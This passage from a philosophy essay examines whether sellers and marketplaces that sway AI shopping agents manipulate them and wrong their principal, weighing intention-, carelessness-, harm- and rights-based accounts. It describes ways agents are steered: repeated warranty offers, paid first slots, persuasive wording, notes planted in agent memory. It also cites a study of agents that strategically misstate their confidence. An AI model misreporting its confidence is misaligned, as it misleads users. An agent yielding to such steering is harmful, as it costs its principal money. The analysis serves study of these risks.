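Repetition can still work on an agent, for a different reason. A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each prompt gives the seller another chance. Suppose a checkout page offers a warranty that Ana doesn't want, and her agent has a 5% chance of accepting each time it sees the offer. If the page makes the offer ten times and the answers are independent, the chance that the agent accepts at least once is

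1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The page has raised the risk that the agent buys the warranty from 5% to 40% without weakening its resistance. Real answers wouldn't be fully independent, because the agent can usually read its earlier refusals. Those might make it more consistent, or it might conclude from the repetition that it has to accept the warranty to finish the purchase. Either way, buying the warranty is a mistake under Ana's mandate, and the seller made it more likely by asking again.

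It is less clear that an agent could be akratic, or weak-willed. An agent might write that the second pair is the better choice and then put the first in the cart. This may not be weakness of will, because an agent's written reasons are an unreliable guide to what drives its choices, and it may simply have produced two outputs that disagree. The agents that kept favouring certain positions after being told to ignore them are also poor examples of akrasia. They are more like a person who knows that two lines are equally long but still sees one as longer than like someone who gives in to temptation.

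Scarcity claims are a familiar way to hurry people, but they had almost no effect in the price audit and made one model less likely to choose the product. A true scarcity claim can also be useful information. If Ana needs headphones by Friday, her agent has good reason to notice that a shop is about to run out. The claim is more likely to pressure Ana herself, who may feel rushed when her agent asks her to approve the cart and mentions that only two pairs are left.

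The useful part of the Mistake Account for AI agents is the general idea of an induced mistake. It covers both an agent that buys a warranty on the tenth prompt and one that gives a slot too much weight. We can apply it without deciding whether a program has a will, because even a calculator has a job to do and makes a mistake when it does that job wrongly.

### When nobody means to mislead

Suppose a headphone maker uses software that writes hundreds of true descriptions, shows them to visiting agents and keeps whichever sells the most. A single rewrite often has little effect, but the software can test many. After a month, the winning description mentions a serial number printed on the housing. Nobody at the company knows why this detail increases sales or has tried to find out.

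On Noggle's 1996 account, the company hasn't manipulated anyone, because it never intended to lead an agent astray. Mills would have to agree, since nobody at the company knows that the serial number is a bad reason. This verdict is too generous, because if manipulation requires an aim to mislead, a company can avoid the charge by making sure it never learns how its own sales pages work.

Marcia Baron's view that recklessness is enough for manipulation leads to a more plausible conclusion, since the company wants agents to buy its headphones and takes no care over how it gets them to. Baron adds that manipulators needn't be aware of what they are doing. Kate Manne supports this with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan seems to be manipulatively trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously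 intend to.

Baron also describes manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing people. Someone who won't even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home is at the opposite extreme. This account describes a character flaw well, but it is too broad to define manipulation. Someone who keeps pressing sound arguments on a person after she has asked him to stop has gone too far, but he hasn't manipulated her.

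Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, is more specific about what a manipulator fails to care about. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if he

1. aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The seller has to care whether its way of selling the headphones shows the buyer the good reasons to buy them, not just know that those reasons exist. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed any reasons. Someone who wants to persuade would have, but the headphone maker's software wouldn't, because it responds only to sales. Klenk likens manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true, whereas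 liars try to communicate something false.

Carelessness may also be easier to prove than an intention to mislead. Noggle thought that people can seldom be sure whether a stranger is acting manipulatively, because they would have to know what the stranger believes and thinks the other person ought to feel. But anyone with access to the headphone maker's software can check whether its rule for choosing descriptions depends on anything besides sales.

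The data sheet poses a problem for Klenk's definition, however. Suppose the software finds that an accurate battery test sells better than the serial number, and the company publishes the test for that reason alone. It would have kept the serial number if that had sold more. By Klenk's definition, the company acts manipulatively even though it has given agents the information they need.

Klenk accepts this result in a similar case, counting a politician as a manipulator when she gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment herself. He does allow that a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating people, even if the marketer doesn't care about the ends of everyone who sees it. But the marketer must still choose the poster because it shows people those benefits. Many companies don't meet this condition,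 since they publish test results simply because the results help them sell.

Klenk could answer that "manipulation" isn't an accusation on his view, since he thinks it is often permissible. But then the word no longer distinguishes the data sheet from the paid slot. The most important difference between them is that the data sheet helps the agent choose well and the slot doesn't, and looking only at the seller's attitude leaves this out.

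### Machines as manipulators

In the headphone example, the company can be blamed. But a seller might let an AI agent run the whole shop, and the agent might start testing descriptions without anyone telling it to. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible views. Manipulation might not require intention, or it might require intention, so machines can't do it. Machines might manipulate only in a looser sense. Or their designers might be at fault for not taking enough care to prevent it.

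Pepp and colleagues considered three responses in a 2022 chapter, "Manipulative Machines". Philosophers could slightly adjust existing theories. They could decide that it doesn't much matter whether machines literally manipulate, as long as describing them that way helps people understand their dealings with machines. Or they could change the concept to fit machines better, an option Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour.

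Simply dropping the requirement of intention doesn't work. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post about the same research, gives the example of Daniel. Another person triggers a sudden desire in him to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The effect bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

One difference between Daniel's case and the software is that the software selects descriptions for their effect, while nothing selected the other person's influence on Daniel for what it would do to him. The serial number is on the page because it made agents buy, much as an orchid looks like a wasp because that look attracted wasps. Such selection is a reasonable substitute for intention in machines, so an influence can be manipulative if it is there because of its effect on the target's choices. This test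 would also cover a ranking system that learns to put the most profitable pair first without anyone selling the slot.

Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts instead with the person being influenced. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's beliefs would still have the same fault. Klenk therefore separates being manipulated from acting manipulatively. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. For Ana's agent, this would make the identification question depend on the evaluation question, because someone would have to find an injustice before saying whether the agent had been manipulated.

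The separation is useful even without that proposal. An honest seller that takes reasonable care may still lead an agent into a mistake, perhaps because the agent's principal wants something unusual. The agent has gone wrong as a manipulated agent does, but the seller hasn't acted manipulatively. This also answers much of Noggle's worry about judging people by standards they can't see, because whether the seller was careless depends on its conduct, even though the mandate determines whether the agent made a mistake.

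### A definition with two conditions

The best version of these accounts combines Noggle's idea of an induced mistake with Klenk's idea of carelessness. A third party manipulates an agent if it tries to sway the agent's choice without caring whether its method gives the agent reasons relevant to the mandate, and the method works by leading the agent into a mistake, as judged by the mandate. Someone who misleads an agent on purpose also meets the first condition, since they would use their method whether or not it gave the agent such reasons. For a machine acting alone, using a method that was selected for its effect on the agent's choice counts as trying to sway that choice.

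Order meets both conditions. The marketplace sells first place without caring what an agent will infer from it, and the agent gives it too much weight. In Frame, the verdict depends on why the seller chose its sentence. A seller that picked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" because the line wins sales manipulates any agent that the wording sways, but one that reported the figure in the most natural way may have caused the same mistake innocently. In Prior, the verdict likewise depends on whether the agent overcounts the articles and whether the seller cared if it would.

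The charity in Kind steer manipulates the agent despite its good motive, because it relies on the pair's position at the top of the list. It could instead have written that it lists this pair first because a volume limit protects hearing, and the agent could then have considered whether Ana would care about that. Tie isn't manipulation, because choosing either of two equally good pairs is no mistake. Data sheet isn't manipulation either, as long as the agent gives the test the weight it deserves, even if the company published the test only to sell headphones.

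This version also covers the serial number case, which an account based on an aim to mislead would not. It still doesn't cover the seller who tells the truth now in order to deceive later.

Another problem arises when two mistakes cancel out. Suppose the best headphones for Ana are second on the list, and the agent is about to choose the first pair because of its paid position. The second seller's software has added a flattering sentence that sways the agent into buying the second pair instead. The sentence works by inducing a mistake, and nobody cared whether it gave the agent a good reason. The second seller has therefore manipulated the agent, even though it only undid the effect of the paid slot. One could accept this and say that the manipulation did no harm, but it is odd to fault the seller with the better product for it.

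The most serious problem is that the definition can count an accurate and relevant data sheet as manipulation because of a flaw in the agent. If Ana's agent is too impressed by exact figures, it may give the data sheet's 40-hour battery test twice the weight it deserves. The test then induces a mistake, and a company that published it only because it helps sales was careless. Avoiding this would require separating the influence the test deserves from the excess, perhaps by comparing Ana's agent with an imagined one that responds only to evidence bearing on her mandate.

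## Manipulation defined by harm or by the person's interests

If manipulation is influence that leaves the principal worse off, we can identify it by comparing the headphones Ana got with the ones she would otherwise have got. We don't have to decide whether an AI agent has beliefs, or how much weight it should have given a battery test. Interest-based accounts are a little more demanding. They count an influence as manipulative if it works against her interests or her will, even when she loses nothing. Both look easier to apply to agents than accounts that depend on what happens inside a mind.

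### What a changed choice costs

The harm to Ana is the difference between two values:

harm = value to Ana of what the agent would have bought − value to Ana of what it bought

The value of a purchase is what the headphones are worth to her minus what she pays. Suppose two pairs are equally good, and each is worth $200 to her. One costs $130. The other costs $147, and its listing calls it the maker's best-selling model. In the price audit by Buecheler and colleagues, that line was worth about $17 to GPT-4o. If it makes the agent buy the dearer pair, the harm is

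(200 − 130) − (200 − 147) = 70 − 53 = $17

Now suppose both pairs cost $130. The line still determines which pair GPT-4o buys, but either purchase is worth $70 to Ana, so the harm is zero. The harm account therefore classifies the same line as manipulation at one price and as innocent at another, although it affects the agent in the same way. Even if Ana cares about her money and not about how her agent reads listings, this implies that a seller could stop manipulating her by matching its rival's price, and start again by raising it, without changing the listing.

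The harm account does better when two mistakes cancel out. On this account, a flattering sentence that merely undoes the effect of a rival's paid slot isn't manipulation, because Ana gains from it.

### Compared with what?

The formula depends on what the agent "would have bought", and the natural baseline is what the same agent would buy without the influence. This baseline is easy to imagine for framing, because the seller could have worded the return rate as its rival did. It is harder to imagine for ordering, because the pairs have to appear in some order. One solution is to average over the possible orders, as Buecheler and colleagues did.

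Competition between sellers causes another problem. Suppose two sellers bid for first place, each charging $17 too much, and the agent buys whatever comes first. If the winner had stayed out, the other seller would have taken the slot and Ana would have overpaid by the same amount. Neither seller left her worse off than she would have been without that seller, yet she lost $17. To count this loss, the baseline has to remove the sale of the slot, not just one seller's bid.

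A second baseline is an ideal agent, one that responds only to relevant evidence. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents act for consumers and businesses, makes a similar comparison, between the consumer welfare that agents achieve and the most the market allows. But some of the shortfall comes from the agent's own incompetence, and measuring harm against an ideal agent would mean blaming sellers for it. In that market, for example, consumers did worse when their agents received more search results.

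Jonathan Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, proposes a comparable standard for people. He argues that manipulation is bad because it is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice that good reflection would have led to. Good reflection is open-minded and serves the person's goals, while bad reflection only bolsters an option she already favours. By this standard, an agent that writes three paragraphs in support of the first pair on the list has not necessarily reflected well.

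The third baseline is Ana choosing for herself. People make mistakes too, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models how delegation addresses them. In its model, three firms sell products of different quality. When people compare two products themselves, they give full weight to whichever attribute, quality or price, has the larger proportional gap, and discount the other by a factor δ between one half and one. An agent avoids this distortion and picks the product with the highest true value to the buyer.

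Suppose Ana is choosing between two pairs. The better pair is worth $200 to her and costs $130, while the plainer pair is worth $160 to her and costs $100. The prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, so price stands out. If δ is 0.7, the better pair seems to offer her 0.7 × 200 − 130 = $10, and the plainer one 0.7 × 160 − 100 = $12. She buys the plainer pair and gets $60 of net value instead of $70.

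Now suppose she delegates the purchase to her agent, which overlooks small price differences. A paid slot leads it to buy the better pair from a shop that charges $135, when it would otherwise have bought the same pair for $132.

| Baseline | Purchase | Value to Ana | Harm from the paid slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | Better pair at $130 | $70 | $5 |
| Same agent, no paid slot | Better pair at $132 | $68 | $3 |
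| Ana herself | Plainer pair at $100 | $60 | −$5 |

Ana shopping for herself is the wrong baseline for judging the marketplace, because it makes the marketplace seem to have done her a favour. An accountant who saves a client $1,000 in tax and quietly keeps $500 has still taken $500 from her. The second row is the best measure of what the marketplace did, because it leaves out both the benefits of delegating and the agent's own carelessness.

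*The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies agents that strategically misstate their confidence, combines two of these baselines in one ratio. It divides the user's loss relative to having an honest agent by what she would have gained from an honest agent over having none. If the honest agent buys as well as the ideal one, the paid slot costs Ana $5 of a possible $10, or 50%. Overpaying by $17 would be a loss of 170%, and anything above 100% means she would have been better off without the agent. In that study, users of a strategic agent with low ability lost more than 100% unless they had good reason to expect honesty.

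In the model by Guo and colleagues, the agent never does worse than the buyer would at fixed prices, but sellers adjust their prices. Shoppers who overreact to price force sellers to keep prices low. Without AI, prices are proportional to δ, so when δ is 0.7, buyers pay 30% less than clear-headed shoppers would for the same two products. Agents that value quality fully remove this pressure, so sellers can raise prices and some buyers can end up worse off than before. The model assumes that the agent knows each buyer's preferences and that sellers can influence it only through price, so the results show the value of an incorruptible agent. Delegation can therefore cost buyers money even when nobody has manipulated them.

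### Honest influence can harm

Guo and colleagues also consider an assistant that recommends the two best products and leaves the choice to the buyer. Some buyers who used to pick the best product over a much cheaper one now compare it with a middling one. The difference in quality is smaller and the difference in price stands out, so they switch to the middling product. They can lose more in quality than they save, even though the best product is still available and has become cheaper. The assistant ranked everything correctly, so if harm were enough for manipulation, an honest and accurate recommendation could be manipulative.

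The data sheet raises the same problem. Suppose an accurate test of sound and battery life persuades Ana's agent to buy headphones that turn out to pinch her ears. She would have been happier with the pair it would otherwise have bought, so the harm is positive and the control case fails. A bad but honest offer raises the problem too. A shop might state plainly that its headphones run for only eight hours, and the agent might buy them because Ana never mentioned battery life. She may regret the purchase even though the shop did not mislead her agent.

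Manipulation can also help its target. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and an infection and refuses to go to the hospital. She sometimes mistakes her son for her late husband, whose advice she would follow. The son waits until she makes this mistake, pretends to be his father and tells her to go. He clearly manipulates her, but he doesn't mean to harm her and probably doesn't. Gorin grants that harm and manipulation often go together, because people tend to resort to manipulation when they have no good reasons to offer, and they often lack good reasons because what they want is bad for the other person.

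According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are "few, if any, defenses" of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. Examples like Mildred's are presumably the reason. A more common view is that harm makes manipulation worse.

The harm account's verdict on Kind steer is unstable for the same reason. If the volume limit protects Ana's hearing and takes away nothing she values, the charity hasn't manipulated anyone. If she works somewhere so noisy that the limit makes the headphones useless, it has, although it did the same thing. On this account, Tie is not manipulation because she loses nothing, and Order may or may not be, depending on whether she is harmed. Gorin describes a similar case in which a cafeteria manager puts the most profitable food first and more customers choose it. He thinks the manager manipulates at least some of them,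 and his judgment doesn't depend on whether the profitable food is any worse.

### Ways that typically go against her interests

Barnhill gives interests a subtler role. She starts from Noggle's early view that a manipulator moves someone away from an ideal, which she thinks is too broad. In one of her fictional examples, Karl Rove tells President Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and a war because he wants to win. Bush is far too self-interested, but Rove has only given him advice. In another example, a father who thinks his daughter's trip to Brazil is too expensive keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be, until she feels guilty and cancels. The father's influence is manipulation and Rove's is not, because Rove appealed to Bush's self-interest, while the father got his daughter to act against hers.

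On Barnhill's account, a person can be manipulated without ending up acting against her own interests. For example, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine manipulates him, even though he benefits. Klenk summarises Barnhill as saying that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest, but she requires only that the target fall short in ways typically not in her self-interest. Alternatively, it is manipulation if the way the target falls short is likely to be against her interests "in the present context". Barnhill imagines Rove secretly working for Bush's opponent. He might stoke a rivalry that usually serves Bush well because this time it will lose Bush votes.

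Ana's agent has no money or hearing of its own to protect, so the relevant interests must be Ana's. In Order, the agent falls short by giving position too much weight. Whether this is typically bad for principals depends on the lists that agents usually read. In shops that put suitable products first, an agent that favors products near the top may do well. On a marketplace that sells first place to the highest bidder, the same habit is more likely to work against Ana's interests, so Barnhill's second condition can cover Order even if her first doesn't. Frame is simpler, because treating equal return rates as unequal is a bad habit in any shop.

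Kind steer exposes a weakness in the clause. If the agent falls short by choosing headphones because they are listed first, and this habit usually costs principals money, then the charity manipulates the agent even though Ana benefits, just as the nurse manipulates her patient. But one could also describe the habit as trusting a health charity's list, and doing that is usually good for people. The verdict depends on which description we use, and the clause doesn't settle that. The problem doesn't arise in Tie, because an agent that picks either of two equally good pairs hasn't fallen short of anything.

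### What she would have chosen

In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a test based on the target's will instead of her interests. On his test, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against her "putative will", which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains as the decision she would have made without the manipulation.

If the agent's decision is the one that counts, the second condition excludes very little, because any influence that changes a choice, including the data sheet, is contrary to what the agent would otherwise have chosen. The data sheet doesn't count as manipulation only because it isn't deceptive. An unlabelled paid slot may well be deceptive, but labelling it ends the deception and therefore the manipulation, however strongly position still affects the agent.

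Noggle's main objection is that influence can be manipulative without deceiving anyone, for example by exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd. The best-seller line works in much the same way. If it is true and implies nothing false, Goodin's test doesn't count it as manipulation, even when it costs Ana $17.

Tie could fail the test, however. If listing one of two equal pairs first suggests to the agent that it is better, the suggestion is false, and the agent would have bought the other pair if the order had been reversed. Kind steer also changes the choice, so it fails if the charity's page presents a ranking by safety as a ranking by overall quality. In both cases, the verdict has little to do with what Ana gains or loses.

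Robert Wechsler, reviewing Goodin's book in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, objects that "putative" basically means "assumed", and he doubts that anyone can assume what the targets of manipulation want. Ana has no view about a pair she has never heard of, but she does want her agent to find her a good pair at a fair price. If that mandate replaces her putative will in the test, a paid slot that costs her $17 goes against it, while an informative data sheet doesn't. Tie no longer fails the test, since either pair gives her what she asked for.

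### Interests, preferences and instructions

Ana's interests are what is good for her, her preferences are what she wants, and her instructions are what she told the agent. These can conflict. If she likes loud music, a volume limit serves her interest in keeping her hearing, goes against her preferences and breaks no instruction. A truthful notice that a $300 pair now costs $190 might lead her agent to buy something she loves, although she told it to spend about $130.

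Ana's mandate is closer to her preferences than to her interests, and that is probably how it should be. If outsiders could steer her agent wherever they thought her interests lay, anyone with a theory of the good life could claim to be helping. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a related objection based on welfare, which is that manipulation replaces the choices of people who are likely to know most about their own lives with those of outsiders who are likely to lack crucial information. Here, the charity doesn't know where Ana will wear her headphones, although it knows a lot about hearing loss.

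The argument is weaker when Ana has told her agent very little, because then the agent is also an outsider making choices about her life. The less she says, the harder it is to show that anyone harmed her. For example, dozens of pairs fit the request "Good headphones for about $130." Suppose an influence moves the agent from a pair with better sound to one with a better battery at the same price. Depending on her tastes, the first might be worth $180 to $210 to her and the second $170 to $220. The harm could then be anything from −$40 to $40, so we can't tell whether the influence harmed her or helped her.

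One way to fill the gap is to assume the tastes of a typical buyer, as the instructions in the mock shop by Allouah and colleagues did. But this gives the wrong answer for anyone with unusual tastes. Her agent could also ask her which she cares about more, though that would take away some of the convenience she wanted. Even if the agent does neither, a pair that costs $17 more and is no better in any respect is worse for her on any reasonable reading of her vague request. Harm is therefore easiest to establish when the agent passes over an option that is cheaper and at least as good in every way.

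### Small risks, many principals

Harm accounts become more plausible if they judge an influence by its expected harm rather than by the outcome of one purchase. An accurate data sheet then doesn't count as manipulation even if the headphones happen to pinch Ana's ears, because accurate tests generally help agents choose well. The best-seller line, however, is still expected to do harm. GPT-4o chose the pair with the line half the time when it cost about $17 more. Without any such line, it chose the more expensive of two identical products in only about 1% of trials, even at a smaller premium of 10%. The expected harm is therefore about half of $17, or $8.50, even though half of the principals pay nothing extra.

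The expected harm in Order is harder to estimate. Selling first place might make worse purchases more likely, but perhaps makers of good headphones can pay more for the slot because fewer customers return them. Only data on who buys the slots could settle this. Tie also looks different if the marketplace sells first place on every list without checking whether the pairs are equally good, because that policy exposes other principals to worse deals even though Ana's purchase leaves her no worse off.

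Some losses are too small for anyone to notice. For GPT-4o, first place alone was worth about $1.30 on a $130 pair. Suppose agents make ten million such purchases, and in half of them first place leads the agent to pay the extra $1.30. Together, their principals lose $6.5 million, but none of them has much reason to complain. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle against manipulation, which Gorin discusses, applies only when the manipulator can foresee that the target will suffer "significant loss", so it would not cover any of these purchases.

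Adding up the losses shows how much an influence matters, but totals can mislead too. In the delegated-shopping model, buyers as a group can gain while some of them lose. Similarly, a volume limit might protect thousands of people's hearing and still be useless to Ana.

Goodin thought that the most troublesome manipulation tends to be "impersonal and self-perpetuating", in a passage that City Ethics quotes. He suggested looking first at who wins regularly and then investigating why. For shopping agents, an auditor could check whether they buy products more often when those products are in paid slots than when the same products, at the same prices, are listed in random order. The auditor needs this comparison because a seller may also win regularly by making better products.

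## Whether the person is wronged, and by whom

If an auditor found that paid slots change what shopping agents buy, that alone would not show that anyone wronged Ana. Wronging her means breaking a duty owed to her in particular, which gives her a complaint that a bystander doesn't have. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. If he is right, someone who thinks the marketplace manipulated Ana's agent still has to explain how that wronged her. Philosophers have offered several explanations, but they were thinking of people who do their own reasoning, so each explanation needs an extra premise to cover Ana.

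### Using her agency

In a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Renzo relies on Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A manipulator leaves the target's ability to act for reasons in place and builds it into his own plan.
2. He turns that ability against itself, so that her own deliberation takes her where he wants.
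3. Someone who does this uses her as a means to his ends.
4. Using her in this way wrongs her.

Renzo explains why the first premise matters in an earlier paper, *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021). Knocking someone out also stops him from acting on his reasons, but it isn't manipulation. Tom Sawyer's pretended enthusiasm for painting the fence works only because his friends decide for themselves to paint it. The harder victims like these try to do what they have reason to do, the further they go wrong.

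Ana didn't deliberate about headphones, so the argument applies to her only if reasoning she has delegated counts as an exercise of her own agency. Garcia-Godinez offers some support for this. He argues that an action through a proxy consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and that both people intentionally contribute to the action. Ana authorised her agent for her own reasons, and the marketplace's plan depends on that authorisation, because first place would be worth nothing if nobody sent agents out with money to spend.

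But honest sellers also depend on her authorisation. A company that publishes a data sheet, for example, counts on people like Ana to send agents that will read it. The second premise distinguishes the marketplace from these sellers, and in Order the reasoning that goes wrong is the agent's. Perhaps the marketplace uses Ana's agency but distorts only her agent's reasoning. A neighbour who borrows her car without asking also exploits something she relies on to get where she wants to go, but he wrongs her by using her property rather than by using her as a means.

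The best answer to this is that delegating is itself a plan. Ana plans to get a good pair by trusting her agent, and the marketplace profits from that trust by using it for another purpose. This works better the more she relies on the agent, which is close to what happens to Tom's friends. The extended argument is plausible, but it is weaker than the original because in this version the distortion is in her plan rather than her thinking.

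If the argument extends to Ana, it also covers Kind steer. Renzo considers manipulators who want only to help the target reach a goal of her own, and says they still impose an end on her, namely that she should reach it. The charity goes further, since Ana never mentioned protecting her hearing. A standard worry about Kantian views is that they seem to rule out any appeal to feeling. This matters less for a shopping agent, since nobody needs to appeal to its feelings.

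### Reducing her autonomy

Many people would say that the marketplace reduced Ana's autonomy. She has a claim to run her life by her own decisions, and manipulation violates that claim by making a decision less her own.

The philosopher Sarah Buss challenged the second step in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators usually depend on the target to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since much of it is benign and courtship may even require some.

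Two cases from Renzo show how far her first point applies. In one, Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. She reasonably decides that she must kill Clint to save the people nearby. In the other, an optical illusion provides equally convincing evidence, and she makes the same decision. Renzo grants that Bianca exercises her autonomy equally well in both cases, but still thinks Al wronged her in the first because he intentionally misled her, whereas nobody misled her in the second.

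Suppose one marketplace sells the top spot on its list, another shuffles its list, and by chance the two lists come out identical. Ana's agent would buy the same headphones from either one. Ana has exactly as much control over her life in both cases, so if she has a complaint against only the first marketplace, a loss of autonomy can't explain it.

Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve ends they chose autonomously. This fits Ana's case quite well. She gave up choosing the pair herself but kept the right to set the standard, and a paid slot can prevent that standard from deciding the purchase. But a shuffled list or a bug in the agent can do the same, so the reply identifies something valuable that Ana has lost without showing that the marketplace wronged her by taking it.

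Buss's second point has less force here. Someone might understandably welcome a little artful behaviour from an admirer, but it is much harder to see why Ana would welcome a paid slot that sways her agent, unless the payments kept her prices down.

### Infringing a right

In an introduction to her paper in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Sophie Gibert explains why manipulation is wrong by appealing to people's rights against interference, which she says are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of this kind. She rejects the usual explanation, which appeals to manipulation's effect on the target's reasoning.

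In one of Gibert's examples, described in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that their high prices will make him willing to pay more for sweaters and ties. Gibert thinks the saleswoman makes his reasoning worse without wronging him. By the same logic, we can't say the marketplace in Order wronged Ana unless we can name a right of hers that it infringed.

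Manipulation may wrong a person by infringing a right not to be misled. Gibert appeals to this right in a case where Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. An unlabelled paid slot might infringe the same right if the list appears to be ranked by quality. But the list misleads Ana's agent, so we would have to count misleading the agent as misleading Ana. A clear label would also remove the complaint.

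A better candidate is a right that others not interfere with one's representative. If someone rewrites the shopping list Ana gave her son, or bribes the friend she sent to look at a flat, she can object before finding out whether the groceries or the flat were any good. But it is hard to say how far this right extends. If it covers every influence on her agent, the data sheet infringes it. If it covers only influence that leads the agent away from its mandate by bad means, it is just a right against the manipulation of one's agent, which is the idea Gibert wanted to do without.

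A narrower right would cover only tampering, such as changing the agent's instructions, editing its stored notes or paying the company that runs it. We have reason to accept such a right whatever we think about manipulation, because it protects arrangements people make with those who act for them. A seller who plants a note in the agent's memory violates this right. But in Order and Frame, the third party only puts material where the agent will read it, which does not. Someone who accepts Gibert's view should probably conclude that Ana has no complaint about Frame, and has one about Order only if the list is misleading.

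Parmer objects that Gibert picks rights case by case without a general theory of them. He also thinks she has to explain why so many people complain about manipulation as such, if the real wrong is always something else. The first objection applies fully to a right concerning representatives, but the second is less pressing for shopping agents, because people have hardly begun to complain about software being manipulated.

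### Breaking the terms of a relationship

Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary between relationships. If she is right, Ana's complaint depends on who swayed her agent. The agent's provider has offered to serve her. A marketplace that sorts its list under the heading "best match" has led her to expect that kind of ranking. The charity presents itself as a source of advice. A headphone maker she has never heard of owes her very little on this view, at least until she becomes its customer.

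This seems too lenient on strangers, since most swindlers are strangers to their victims. Greenspan could reply that strangers owe one another some minimum of honesty. But people owe that minimum to everyone, so we would need one of the other arguments to justify it.

A second difficulty is that the stronger party often writes the terms. A marketplace could include a clause, which few people would read, saying that payment may affect the order of listings. If such a clause is not to clear the marketplace too easily, the terms would have to depend on what Ana could reasonably expect as well as on what she clicked to accept.

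### Replacing her choice with an outsider's

Sunstein thinks Kantians and welfarists (who judge actions by their effects on people's well-being) can agree that manipulation is wrong, though for different reasons. His welfarist reason is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. The same reason counts against the charity's steering.

Delegation complicates this comparison, because Ana's agent makes the choice and may not know her well. A marketplace with ten years of her orders could know far more about her taste than an agent she installed last week. But that knowledge doesn't help her if the marketplace shows every shopper the highest bidder's product first. The argument should therefore be about motives as well as knowledge, because outsiders who gain from a particular choice will seldom choose well for Ana, even if they know a lot about her.

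This is a good reason to adopt a general rule against such influence, but it gives little reason to think that each instance wrongs someone. It applies least well to the charity, which is well informed about hearing loss and wants nothing for itself.

Noggle's explanation has a similar limitation. He holds that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes and mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this misses something, because people often experience manipulation as a violation. Ana is asleep when her agent reads the list, so she feels no violation. The explanation therefore leaves out less in her case than if someone had manipulated her directly, but a mistake by her agent still isn't the same as a wrong to her.

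### Harmless influence and failed influence

These arguments lead to different conclusions in two variations on the cases. In the first, the paid slot holds the best pair for Ana, and her agent chooses that pair partly because it comes first. In the second, the seller in Frame phrases its return rate to sway agents, but Ana's agent runs on Llama-3.3-70B, which the phrasing doesn't affect.

| Reason for saying someone wronged Ana | The paid slot holds the best pair | The wording has no effect |
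|---|---|---|
| He used her agency as a means | Yes, if delegated reasoning counts as hers | No, though he tried to |
| He reduced her autonomy | No, since she gets what her standard required | No |
| He infringed a right | Perhaps, if the slot misleads | No |
| He broke the terms of a relationship | Yes, if the marketplace implied a ranking by merit | Probably not, since the seller is a stranger |
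| He replaced her choice with an outsider's | Not to her cost in this purchase | No |

Someone can plausibly wrong Ana without making her worse off. A stranger who lets himself into her empty house, takes a nap and leaves no trace has wronged her. Whether the paid slot is a similar intrusion depends on how far her agent's choice counts as her own, and the extended version of Renzo's argument leaves room for doubt about that. Greenspan's explanation is more secure here, because a commitment can be broken even when the result is good.

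When an influence fails, most of the arguments imply that Ana has nothing to be compensated for, though she could still think badly of whoever tried it. The exception is a marketplace that has promised to rank by merit, because it breaks that promise when it sells the slot, even if her agent ignores position. Similarly, an umpire who takes a bribe betrays both teams even if he calls every play correctly. For the same reason, Ana may have a complaint in Tie, even though her agent makes no mistake and she loses nothing. The marketplace wronged her slightly if it had said that it breaks ties by lot, but it probably didn't wrong her if it had said nothing about ties.

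### "She knew the risks"

A marketplace could reply that Ana chose to use a fallible agent and must live with the consequences. Garcia-Godinez thinks principals accept a risk in return for the benefits of acting through someone else. Renzo adds in a note that a person who recklessly or negligently exposes himself to manipulation may keep some responsibility for what follows.

But accepting that something may go wrong is different from allowing others to make it go wrong. A cyclist in heavy traffic accepts the risk that a driver will misjudge a gap, but not that a driver will aim at her. Ana accepted that her agent might misread a page or miss a cheaper shop. This weakens any complaint she makes to the provider about ordinary mistakes, especially if the provider warned her about them. It barely weakens her complaint against a marketplace that studied how agents go wrong and sold access to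 those weaknesses.

### "Bargaining is adversarial"

A seller could say instead that buying and selling is a contest in which each side looks after itself. Gibert thinks no one is wronged when a negotiator plays on someone's ego, or when a basketball player's taunts provoke an opponent into risky plays.
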